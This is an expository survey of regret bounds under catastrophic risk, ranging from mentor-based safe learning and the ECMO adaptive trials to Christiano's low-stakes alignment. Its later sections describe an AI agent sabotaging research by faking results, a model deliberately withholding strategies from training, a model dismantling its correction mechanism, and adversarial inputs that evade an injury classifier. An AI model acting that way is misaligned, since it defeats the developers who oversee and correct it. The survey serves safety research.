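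With probability 1, the learner eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking for help tends to zero. The safety theorem covers any event that hasn't happened before and that a program of limited complexity could recognise. With high probability, the learner never causes that event for the first time. The designers don't have to name the event or know that it is bad.

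The proof relies on an imaginary world that behaves exactly like the real one until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever after. Both worlds predict the same observations before the event, so no evidence up to that point can count against the imaginary one. As long as the learner still considers that world possible, causing the event has a pessimistic value of zero, so the learner chooses another action or defers to the mentor.

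This protection fails with probability at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the learner's initial belief in the imaginary world. If w is one in a million, lowering this bound to 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. A learner that pessimistic has to consider an enormous number of unlikely worlds. It also avoids new events that would have been harmless or good, since the theorem doesn't distinguish them from harmful ones.

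Cohen and Hutter's guarantee covers the whole run at once, which is almost ideal for someone who fears a single disaster. But it doesn't limit how many questions the learner asks or how long the learner takes to match the mentor. They note that traps make regret bounds impossible in environments this general, and that the learner's calculations are intractable except for very simple lists of worlds.

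### A safe mentor

All these guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. If his risk of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 per round, his chance of getting through a million rounds without one is about 0.005%. A learner that caused a catastrophe immediately would then have a regret of only 0.00005. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

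The mentor also has to be available. If each answer took one minute, 100,000 questions would take one person about ten months of full-time work, and 720,000 would take about six years. In the model, the answer arrives before the learner has to act, which would be hard to arrange for a car at high speed.

However, Cohen and Hutter's algorithm, like the others here, only requires the mentor to show what he would do, not to judge the learner's plans. They point out that a supervisor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if he would never carry it out himself.

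### A known class of policies

Hedge can converge on the mentor's policy only if the list includes a policy close to it. Suppose the best policy on the list disagrees with the mentor in 1% of rounds. In the one-dimensional example, the learner could then make 10,000 mistakes in a million rounds, each with an added risk of up to 1 in 10,000. These added risks could sum to 1, and the chance of survival could fall to about 37%.

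A richer class is more likely to include the mentor's policy, but the list of policies quickly becomes too long to use. Over a million rounds, it can contain up to 2.7 million policies if the Littlestone dimension is 1, and up to about 10⁵⁴ if the dimension is 10. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because of the computation this list requires.

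### A usable measure of similarity

The learner doesn't need to know L, but the guarantee depends on it. If L is 100 instead of 1, the total added risk in one dimension rises from 0.01 to 1. Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on X-rays, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a similarity measure based only on size would wrongly treat the two spots as similar, and a suitable measure would have to place them far apart.

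Without local generalization, the problem is impossible even when the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are well spread. Any disagreement with the mentor could be fatal, so the learner would have to avoid all mistakes.

In practice, the learner would have to judge similarity with some method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of deciding when to ask for help in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent should collect a coin. Agents trained on this game are known to learn a different goal that matches the intended one only during training. Asking for help consistently improved their performance, but agents that used methods based on their internal state asked only after they had made mistakes.

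Trinh and colleagues found signs that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin. If so, a method that relies on that state could not distinguish two scenes that differ only in the coin's position, however different the right actions were. The distance between the scenes would be zero, and local generalization would fail for every value of L. Asking for help late can still improve the result in a game, but it is useless after an irreversible error.

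*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, covering 23 methods in 19 environments and more than 2,600 learned policies. An agent that had mastered its training tasks faced unfamiliar ones, and at every step it either acted or gave control to a simulated expert it had never worked with before.

No method was consistently the best, and all fell well short of a near-optimal policy trained with the expert on the test tasks themselves. Danesh and colleagues attribute this gap to the simple kinds of policy the methods considered, not to how they selected among those policies. Their results suggest that deciding when to ask for help is difficult even when the expert is always available and the agent can retry after a failure.

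These experiments score each method by its average reward per episode, minus a penalty for each step under the expert's control, so they don't measure how well it avoids catastrophe. If each episode's reward lies between 0 and 1, a method with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing completely in each episode loses at most 0.001 per episode on average, but has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without such a failure.

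## Adaptive medical trials where each error is a patient

A clinical trial that compares a good treatment with a bad one must give some patients the bad one. If half the patients get each treatment throughout, the trial's regret grows in proportion to its size. An adaptive trial instead makes later patients more likely to get whichever treatment has done better so far, as a bandit algorithm does. In the 1980s, doctors at the University of Michigan tried this with newborns who were likely to die.

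### One infant and eleven

Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, compared conventional ventilator care with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), an artificial lung that oxygenates the blood outside the body. They expected about 90% of infants to survive on ECMO and about 10% without it. They wanted a randomised comparison but were reluctant to withhold a lifesaving treatment from every other infant. So they used a method called randomised play-the-winner, which works like drawing balls from an urn:

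1. Put one ECMO ball and one conventional ball in the urn.
2. For each infant, draw a ball at random, give the treatment it names, and put the ball back.
3. If the infant recovers, add a ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, add a ball for the other one.
4. Once ten balls of one kind have been added, stop drawing and give that treatment to everyone.

The first infant drew ECMO and survived. The second drew conventional care and died, which left three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The next eight all drew ECMO and survived. That brought the number of added balls to ten, and two more infants then received ECMO without a draw. In total, eleven infants received ECMO and one received conventional care. All eleven survived to leave hospital, but three died later, two from conditions they were born with and one after a brain haemorrhage during ECMO.

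Such a lopsided split was likely from the start. If ECMO always works and conventional care always fails, every infant adds an ECMO ball and the urn never holds more than one conventional ball. On average, two of the first ten infants receive conventional care, but in 36% of trials at most one does. Bartlett and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. With three pairs, the chance that at most one infant receives conventional care falls to 13%.

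### The regret of play-the-winner

Play-the-winner doesn't have sublinear regret in general. Each time the better treatment fails, the urn gains a ball for the worse one, however strong the evidence against it. If the better treatment fails with probability a and the worse one with probability b, the share of patients who get the worse one tends to

a / (a + b),

which is zero only if the better treatment never fails.

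*Adaptive Allocation Theory in Clinical Trials* notes that an older rule without an urn, which repeats a treatment after a success and switches after a failure, has the same limit. This rule makes the formula easy to check. At the survival rates Bartlett and colleagues expected, a run on ECMO lasts 10 patients on average and a run on conventional care lasts 1.1, so 1.1 of every 11.1 patients, or 10%, receive conventional care.

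| Survival on better treatment | Survival on worse treatment | Long-run share on worse treatment | Avoidable deaths per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 80 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 33% | 33 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 42% | 83 |

In a trial of a million patients with the rates in the top row, the urn would give conventional care to about 100,000 patients, and UCB1 would give it to about 43 if the averages were exact. In a trial of ten patients, the urn gives conventional care to 2.6 on average and UCB1 gives it to two, so the difference between linear and logarithmic regret hardly matters in a trial as small as Michigan's.

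### Why the result convinced so few people

The Michigan trial had very low regret because only one infant received the worse treatment, but this also made it weak evidence. All eleven infants on ECMO survived, which implies with 95% confidence that at least 76% of such infants survive on it. The one infant on conventional care died, which is compatible with a survival rate of up to 95% on that treatment.

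According to Ware's *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (1989), critics pointed out that the infant who received conventional care was the most severely ill in the study. Another centre had meanwhile reported that all 15 of its infants survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation.

Bartlett and colleagues relied on past patients for comparison. Before their unit used ECMO, over 90% of infants who met the trial's entry criteria had died there. They also reported on the first ten infants who met the criteria after the trial. Eight received ECMO and survived, and the other two did not receive it and died.

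Later analyses confirm that the case for stopping early depends heavily on trusting such records. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) simulates a design that starts by assuming about 20% of infants survive on conventional care. If the true survival rates are 80% with ECMO and 20% with conventional care, the design stops after a median of two patients per treatment and declares ECMO superior 83% of the time. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) concludes that ending the Michigan trial at that point seems sensible only if one already believed ECMO probably had an effect.

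A standard bandit algorithm would have produced even less evidence about conventional care. After the first two infants, Thompson sampling with no prior information would have given the third an 83% chance of ECMO, compared with 75% under the urn scheme. After ten infants, the chance would have been 98%, compared with 92% under the urn scheme.

### Boston and the United Kingdom

Ware and his medical colleagues in Boston decided that the Michigan data didn't justify routine use of ECMO. They designed a new trial that limited the number of deaths directly. It assigned infants to the two treatments at random in equal numbers until the fourth death on either one, and then gave every later infant the other treatment. The second phase would end at the fourth death on that treatment, so at most eight infants could die in the trial.

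The limit on deaths determined how much the trial could find out. Ware calculated the trial's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference, for survival rates of 20% and 80%:

| Deaths allowed on each treatment | Power |
|---|---|
| 3 | 55% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 5 | 84% |

O'Rourke, Crone and colleagues (1989) report in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and conventional medical therapy in neonates* that four of the ten infants on conventional care died before randomisation stopped, and none of the nine on ECMO did. Of the next 20 infants, all on ECMO, one died.

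The 40% death rate on conventional care was much lower than the Boston doctors had expected, since 11 of 13 similar infants in their records had died. Ware acknowledges that they found this group by searching the records for infants with high mortality. The difference could be chance with numbers this small, but it gives some support to those who distrusted historical comparisons.

Some of Ware's colleagues thought that the trial should have continued randomising after the fourth death. In a comment published with Ware's paper, the statistician Donald Berry argued that the earlier evidence was already ample and that assigning any infant to conventional care had been unethical. He also noted that the Michigan infants generally had worse prospects than the Boston ones, which could explain part of the difference in death rates.

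*UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996) randomised 185 infants from 55 hospitals, with equal allocation to each treatment. The independent committee monitoring the data advised stopping early because ECMO had a clear advantage.

| Trial | Assignment | Deaths on conventional care | Deaths on ECMO |
|---|---|---|---|
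| Michigan | Play-the-winner | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Boston | Equal until the fourth death, then ECMO only | 4 of 10 | 1 of 29 |
| United Kingdom | Equal | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 |

The UK figures compare infants by the treatment they were assigned, and 84% of those assigned to ECMO received it. The death rates differ by 26 percentage points, so about 24 of the infants who died after being assigned to conventional care would probably have lived if assigned to ECMO. At the UK death rates, play-the-winner would have given conventional care to about 66 infants instead of 92 and avoided roughly seven deaths. But that is an average, and in simulations reported in *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009), play-the-winner gave more infants conventional care than ECMO in 114 of 10,000 trials.

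The UK trial had by far the highest regret, and it also settled the question. Elbourne, Field and Mugford pooled the randomised trials in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants* (2002) and found that ECMO prevented about one death for every three infants treated. The UK data dominate this estimate, and the reviewers note that two of the trials had been difficult to interpret because of their unusual designs. Macrae and Field say in *Our study 20 years on* (2016) that the poor quality of the two early American trials held back wider use of ECMO. Infants who missed out on ECMO for that reason aren't counted in any trial's regret.

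### Patient benefit against statistical power

Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, measured this conflict in simulations. Their basic trial has 148 patients, a control treatment with a success rate of 0.3 and a new treatment with a success rate of 0.5. Another has 423 patients and four treatments, one with a success rate of 0.5 and the others with 0.3. They simulated each design 10,000 times.

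One of the designs gives each patient the treatment with the highest Gittins index. This rule maximises the expected number of successes when later successes count for slightly less. A treatment's index is the success rate at which an alternative with a known rate would be equally worth choosing. With a discount of 1% per patient, an untried treatment has an estimated success rate of 0.5 but an index of 0.87, because trying it could help in choosing treatments for later patients.

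| Design | Successes among 148 patients | Power | Successes among 423 patients | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 59 | 81% | 148 | 81% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 80% | 172 | 88% |
| UCB | 66 | 80% | 172 | 88% |
| Gittins index | 70 | 36% | 198 | 43% |
| Gittins index with protected control group | – | – | 182 | 93% |
| Best treatment for everyone | 74 | – | 212 | – |

In the smaller trial, the Gittins design has 11 more successes than equal randomisation but less than half the statistical power. It gives the control treatment to only 19 patients on average, too few for a reliable comparison. It also tends to underestimate the treatment it stops assigning, because there are no later results to offset early ones that were poor by chance.

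Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many later patients the result will affect. Suppose doctors adopt the new treatment only if the trial detects the difference. Each later patient then has a 36% chance of receiving it under the Gittins design and an 81% chance under equal randomisation. Because the new treatment adds 0.2 successes per patient, equal randomisation gains about 0.09 expected successes for each later patient. It therefore produces more successes overall once more than about 124 later patients depend on the result.

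That makes the Gittins design a poor choice for a common disease, but if the disease is rare, the trial may already include most of the people who will have it over the next several years. Villar and colleagues also simulated a trial of 80 patients with four treatments, where equal randomisation had a power of only 30% and produced 36 successes. The Gittins design produced about 42.

Thompson sampling and UCB look like better compromises, because they keep assigning some patients to each treatment. In the smaller trial they gain six or seven successes and lose almost no power. But part of that power comes from a slightly higher false positive rate. When the treatments were equal, more than 6% of trials found a difference, compared with about 5% under equal randomisation.

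With four treatments, the protected design reserves one patient in four for the control and assigns the rest by Gittins index. It produces more successes and has more power than Thompson sampling. The control gets about as many patients as under equal randomisation, and the best new treatment gets many more.

The Gittins design treats more patients successfully than UCB does in trials of this size, even though its theoretical regret guarantee is weaker. It can permanently abandon a treatment, so it can't guarantee sublinear expected regret on every problem. It stops giving the better treatment in 0.35% of runs, compared with 17% for a simpler design that always chooses the treatment with the best record so far.

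All these designs need each patient's result before the next patient arrives. Results came in time in Michigan, where the outcome was usually clear within days, but this is rare in medicine.

According to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020), the ECMO controversy was the main reason trials rarely used adaptive randomisation for the next 20 years. Some prominent cancer trials, including BATTLE and I-SPY 2, have since used it as one part of their design. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025) describes continuing reluctance to use bandit methods because they reduce statistical power and make the data difficult to analyse. It proposes a design that uses pure exploration in the final, confirmatory phase.

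### Nash regret

A different response to unfair trials is to change how regret combines the results of different patients. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, replace the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which economists call Nash social welfare. If μₜ is the expected reward in round t and μ* is the expected reward of the best arm, then

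Nash regret = μ* − (μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T)^(1/T).

The geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so Nash regret is at least as large as ordinary regret per round. It is much larger when a few patients do very badly. The table compares three ways of treating patients when the best treatment has a survival rate of 0.9:

| Plan | Ordinary regret per patient | Nash regret |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets a treatment with survival 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
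| Every tenth patient gets survival 0.1, the others 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Each patient has a 1 in 10 chance of survival 0.1, otherwise 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Ordinary regret is the same whether a plan sacrifices every tenth patient or chooses the victims by lot, and about as many patients die either way. Nash regret is higher for the first plan because it depends on each patient's expected survival, which is 0.82 for everyone when the victims are chosen by lot.

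*Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) addresses this by taking the geometric mean over the treatments given in each run and then averaging over runs. The lottery's regret then rises to about 0.18 as well. But if a treatment never works, giving it to even one patient makes the geometric mean for the whole run zero. A learner with no information about two treatments can't guarantee avoiding this, even with its first patient.

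When every treatment has some chance of success, a bound on Nash regret still bounds only an average, because the logarithm of the geometric mean is the ordinary average of the logarithms of the rewards. In a trial with T patients, each patient has a weight of 1/T, which shrinks as the trial grows. *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits* (2023) says that the geometric mean can be large only if the expected reward in every round is large enough, but this holds only loosely in a long trial. With a million patients, giving one of them a survival rate of 0.1 instead of 0.9 raises Nash regret by 0.000002.

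Given the horizon T in advance, Barman and colleagues' algorithm has Nash regret of order √(K ln T / T) for K arms, which is nearly the best possible. For two treatments and a million patients, that is about 0.0053, ignoring constants. If this were a bound on ordinary regret per patient, about 6,600 patients could get the treatment with survival 0.1. As a bound on Nash regret, it limits that number to about 2,700, but they could still all be the last patients in the trial.

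*Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) considers a wider family of averages, called p-means, in which p sets how much weight the worst-off patients receive. For the harmonic mean, which is one of them, a bound of 0.0053 would allow about 730 such patients. The averaging disappears only in the limit, where the measure becomes the worst-off patient's result.

### A learning algorithm in a dental trial

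In 2023, a trial called Oralytics used a learning algorithm to choose interventions for people at risk of dental disease. Participants had a phone app and an electric toothbrush with sensors. Before each morning and evening brushing, the algorithm decided whether to send them a message, such as feedback on their brushing. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes the algorithm as a generalisation of Thompson sampling that accounts for each person's circumstances.

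The planners had little data for designing the algorithm. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), the earlier study they used had recorded 32 people's brushing for 28 days without sending any messages, so it could not show how people would respond to them.

A regret bound holds only if the software does what the proof describes, so it offers no protection against missing data or a programming error. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes a team that ran a pilot with 10 participants before its main trial. The main trial enrolled 70 people for 70 days each, with about five starting every two weeks, so an early fault would have reached only a few of them. The team also built an automatic system to monitor the algorithm while it ran.

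After the trial, the team resampled the data to re-examine its design choices and study how the algorithm had behaved. With two decisions a day, the algorithm had up to 9,800 opportunities to make a mistake, but its worst possible mistake was to send an unhelpful message or leave out a useful one. Even a complete success would therefore be weak evidence that a similar algorithm could safely choose between life-support treatments.

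## Christiano's low-stakes setting for AI alignment

The Oralytics algorithm could learn from its mistakes because each one did little harm. In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, made this an explicit assumption. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Christiano proposed working first on the case where any small number of decisions matters little, which he called low-stakes alignment.

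In this setting, people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. A deployed system will sometimes receive inputs unlike those it trained on and may act badly on them. Developers can retrain it on the new inputs, and if every decision has low stakes, the bad ones it makes in the meantime do little total harm. Christiano wanted to set aside the problem of unfamiliar inputs and concentrate on finding a training objective that rewards the right behaviour.

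The low-stakes assumption excludes some of the most feared scenarios. It requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or seize resources from people. If they try, retraining must change their behaviour before they do anything irreversible.

### What the bound measures

Suppose the AI receives an input and produces an output in each of T rounds. Christiano's target uses the following quantities:

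- Uₜ(y) is the expected total utility if the AI gives output y in round t and then behaves as an aligned system would in all later rounds.
- ρ is the most that one decision can cost, meaning the largest possible difference between Uₜ(y) and Uₜ(y′).
- k is the latency, the number of decisions the AI makes before developers can retrain it on the results of an earlier one.

The goal is to achieve total utility within order ρk√T of an aligned model's. The product ρk is roughly the most damage the system can do before retraining corrects it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) call a deployment low-stakes if ρk is small relative to the total value at stake.

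Unlike the losses in the standard protocol, Uₜ includes the later effects of a decision. The learner that broke a machine in its first round and then lost 1 in every round had a regret of at most 1. In Christiano's accounting, the loss from its first decision is about a million over a million rounds. Irreversible harm therefore makes ρ large in his bound.

### Splitting a long run into single decisions

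Christiano shows that total regret equals the sum of the costs of individual decisions, even though each decision can affect all later ones. For k = 1, let yₜ be the AI's output in round t and yₜ* the output an aligned model would give in the same situation.

1. If an aligned model made every decision, the expected utility would be U₁(y₁*).
2. The utility that the AI actually achieves is U_T(y_T), since no decisions remain after round T.
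3. If an aligned model takes over after the AI outputs yₜ, its next output is y*ₜ₊₁. So Uₜ(yₜ) and Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁) describe the same course of events and are equal in expectation.
4. The cost of the decision in round t is Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ). When we add up these costs, the second term for each round cancels the first term for the next one. Only U₁(y₁*) − U_T(y_T) remains, which is the total regret.

Here is an example with three rounds:

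| Round | Utility if aligned from this round on | Utility if aligned only after this round | Cost of the AI's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 2 | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| 3 | 95 | 93 | 2 |

The losses add up to 7, the difference between the 100 an aligned model would have achieved and the 93 the AI achieved. The first error may have caused trouble in all three rounds, but the sum includes it only once.

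This is now an ordinary online learning problem, with these costs as the losses. If the losses are convex and one fixed model is aligned throughout, gradient descent has regret of order ρ√T. Christiano's target allows a further factor of k for the delay.

In the convex case, a smaller factor is enough. Suppose developers retrain the system after every block of k decisions. Each block then counts as one round with a loss of up to ρk, and there are T/k blocks, so the regret is of order ρk·√(T/k), or ρ√(kT).

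### Cheap decisions and expensive ones

The table, which omits constants, describes a hypothetical system that makes 100 million decisions, is retrained after every 1,000 decisions, and has a total of 100 million units of value at stake.

| Most one decision can cost (ρ) | Possible damage before the first retraining (ρk) | Bound (ρk√T) | Bound relative to the total at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 million | a tenth |
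| 10 | 10,000 | 100 million | equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 100,000 times |

If an aligned model would have achieved all the possible value, the bound with ρ = 1 guarantees that the system preserves at least nine tenths of it. The smaller expression ρ√(kT) limits the loss to about 316,000, or 0.3% of the total.

With ρ = 1,000,000, neither the bound nor the smaller expression, which gives 316 billion, guarantees anything. A better learning algorithm couldn't fix this, because the system makes 1,000 decisions before its first retraining. A single decision can destroy 1% of everything at stake, so 100 bad decisions are enough to lose it all.

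If the aligned model's output is the best one in every round, then in every row of the table the counting inequality allows k√T (10 million) errors of the largest possible size. In this setting, people's protection from severe errors comes from the assumption that ρ is small.

Longer deployment helps only if the stakes of each decision stay low. If ρ = 1 and every decision adds one unit to the total at stake, the bound equals that total after a million decisions, a tenth of it after 100 million, and a hundredth after 10 billion.

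### The step to neural networks

The √T bound for gradient descent holds only for convex losses. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and Christiano acknowledges that he can't easily prove a bound for them.

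Christiano's case for expecting similar behaviour is heuristic. If gradient descent can't find the best model, this should hurt aligned and unaligned systems alike, so he thinks it's reasonable to compare the AI with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method would also need an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this view, and he said he would revise it if new evidence contradicted it.

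Comparing the AI with the best learnable model weakens the guarantee, however. Suppose that model makes an avoidable error in 1% of decisions. An AI that matches it has zero regret but makes a million avoidable errors in 100 million decisions. Developers worried about competition from unaligned systems might accept that error rate, but the guarantee doesn't protect the people whom the errors harm.

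The comparator may also change over time, because Christiano wants to compare the AI at each stage with an aligned model of similar ability. The usual bound assumes one fixed comparator. He suggests instead comparing the AI with the most capable aligned model at the end of training, though he expects that to be harder. If no single model does well throughout, early gains could offset later errors, as they did for Hedge.

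### Faster rates for training on preferences

More recent work gives regret bounds for an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models. In RLHF, people choose the best of several responses to a prompt. Developers fit a reward model that predicts these choices, then shift the language model toward responses with a higher predicted reward. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original version.

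Earlier analyses of this process obtained regret of order ln T. Kang (2026) proves in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods* that regret stays below a constant however many prompts the system answers. The result also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

A constant regret bound is much better than one that grows as √T, but Kang's assumptions exclude the changing conditions that Christiano's argument is meant to handle. Kang assumes that all prompts come independently from one fixed distribution, and that the best response to every prompt beats all the others by at least a fixed margin. The proof covers some neural networks without requiring convexity, but it assumes that every round of training finds the exact best fit.

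Kang also counts only the response that the current reward model ranks highest. During learning, the system draws its responses at random, giving response a to prompt x with probability proportional to

π₀(a | x)·e^(ηR(x, a)),

where π₀ is the original model's probability, R is the estimated reward and η sets how strongly rewards change the probabilities. If rewards lie between −B and B, every response keeps at least e^(−2ηB) times its original probability. With η = 1 and B = 1, this factor is 0.135. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful response to 1 prompt in 10,000. The trained system still gives it at least about 1,350 times in 100 million draws on average, even if the reward model ranks it last. Kang's regret includes none of these responses.

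The proof depends on this continued sampling, which produces feedback about every kind of response. The measure behind the older ln T results scores the random responses, but it compares them with an ideal system that randomises in the same way, so it doesn't penalise harmful responses that the ideal system would give just as often.

The constant can also be large. Suppose there are two responses per prompt, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the training loss on the feedback differs between wrong reward models and the right one by an average of 0.01. Kang's formula then gives a constant more than 15 million times the largest possible error. For comparison, √T is 10,000 at 100 million prompts.

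Kang tested the result in a small simulation with six possible responses and 200 rounds. Total regret levelled off at an average of between 5.5 and 7.5 after about 100 rounds. But one of the two responses in each round was chosen uniformly at random, so the worst of the six appeared in at least 33 rounds on average without adding to the regret. Kang did no experiments with language models and cautions against applying the numbers to full-scale training.

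### Harm in small pieces

Christiano imagines a low-stakes world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. He doesn't claim that this world is safe. AI systems could still do enormous harm there if people couldn't understand what the steps were for.

Retraining reinforces whatever people reward, so it can't correct harm they don't recognise. Suppose each of 100 million decisions does half a unit of damage that nobody notices, so people rate every decision as perfect. Regret measured by their ratings is zero, even though half of the total value is lost.

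The telescoping argument avoids this problem by assuming that developers know the exact utility of every output. Christiano accepts that they can't know this, partly because the consequences of some decisions stay unknown for years. He regards finding a good enough objective as the main remaining difficulty in the low-stakes setting.

### Training against catastrophic failures

Christiano divides alignment roughly into the low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes. He started with the low-stakes problem because he knew how to define it. In the second problem, he worries that a model will meet new conditions and respond by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. A single such decision would end the retraining that the regret bound relies on. The formal results on traps and mentors deal with a simplified version of this problem.

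In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out an early experiment that Christiano had proposed. They defined high-stakes reliability as avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in deployment, and used injuries in fiction as a harmless substitute for catastrophe. One language model continued a three-sentence story excerpt, and another, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character was injured.

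In adversarial training, people look for inputs on which a model fails, and developers train the model on those inputs. Contractors wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier accepted as safe, and some used a tool that suggested wording changes. After developers trained the classifier on these passages, the time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

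Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary passages. In a test set of about 100,000 passages, 2,447 contained injuries, and the classifier missed 2 of these both before and after the training. At that rate, it would let through about 2,000 injuries in 100 million passages. Its average performance is excellent, but it would be useless if every injury were a catastrophe.

Random testing is an impractical way to establish the reliability such a setting requires. To show with 95% confidence that a filter fails less than once in 100 million passages, testers would need to check about 300 million without finding a failure. Ziegler and colleagues therefore also measured how hard it was to find failures deliberately, but the difficulty depends on who is searching. Contractors tended to find borderline cases, whereas the researchers used the same tool to find passages with direct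 injuries that the classifier still accepted.

According to *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, published later in 2022, the project originally aimed to build a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injurious continuation. The project didn't achieve this, even though the team had chosen the task for its simplicity.

### A safety case that tolerates some errors

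Buhl and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, revisit the low-stakes setting and outline a safety case. In a safety case, developers argue step by step from evidence that their system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example is a somewhat superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results.

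The developers would train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who is right. The safety case needs four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. Debaters that play this well give wrong answers in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit ε.
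4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

Because the debates may miss certain errors, the fourth claim assumes that every remaining error is the worst possible one. Suppose that sabotaging a research project takes at least 50 bad actions, the agent takes 10,000 actions per project, and its error rate ε is 0.1%. The agent then makes about 10 errors per project, which is too few to sabotage it.

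That calculation is valid only if the error rate holds within each project. Over 100 projects, an average rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 errors, all of which could occur in the same project. Retraining is supposed to prevent such a burst of errors, but in this example it would have to happen more often than every 50 actions to guarantee stopping one in time.

To keep projects separate, the agent would work in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and send out a research paper. The developers would then reset the datacentre and use the paper only if it survived several further debates about whether its claims were true. In 2026, AI agents under test or in training affected outside systems. These incidents make it harder to assume that errors during learning do little harm, but they aren't failures of any regret bound.

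Buhl and colleagues also give a version of Christiano's bound that allows for mistakes in the debates themselves:

regret of order ρk√T + ρε′T.

The new term grows in proportion to T. With ρ = 1, k = 1,000 and ε′ = 1%, it is 1 million after 100 million decisions, compared with 10 million for the older term. The two are equal at 10 billion decisions, after which the new term is larger. The bound on average loss per decision never falls below 0.01, however long the system runs.

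Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. One major gap is that nobody knows how to rule out that a model deliberately avoids trying certain strategies during training, so that training never reinforces them. The choice of judges also matters, because errors that exploit a consistent human bias would not average out.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a system after its development, while established safety-critical industries use them to guide decisions about hazards throughout a system's life. For the low-stakes argument, the industry practice would mean designing the deployment from the start so that single decisions can do little damage, instead of checking at the end whether ρ is small.

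Buhl and colleagues expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems won't meet the low-stakes condition. If a few errors can cause a disaster, the fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails because retraining comes too late. One of their ideas is to have the agent generate many candidate actions and apply the debate training to these before it carries one out. They think this might repair the third claim but only part of the fourth, since one bad action that passes the check could be catastrophic.
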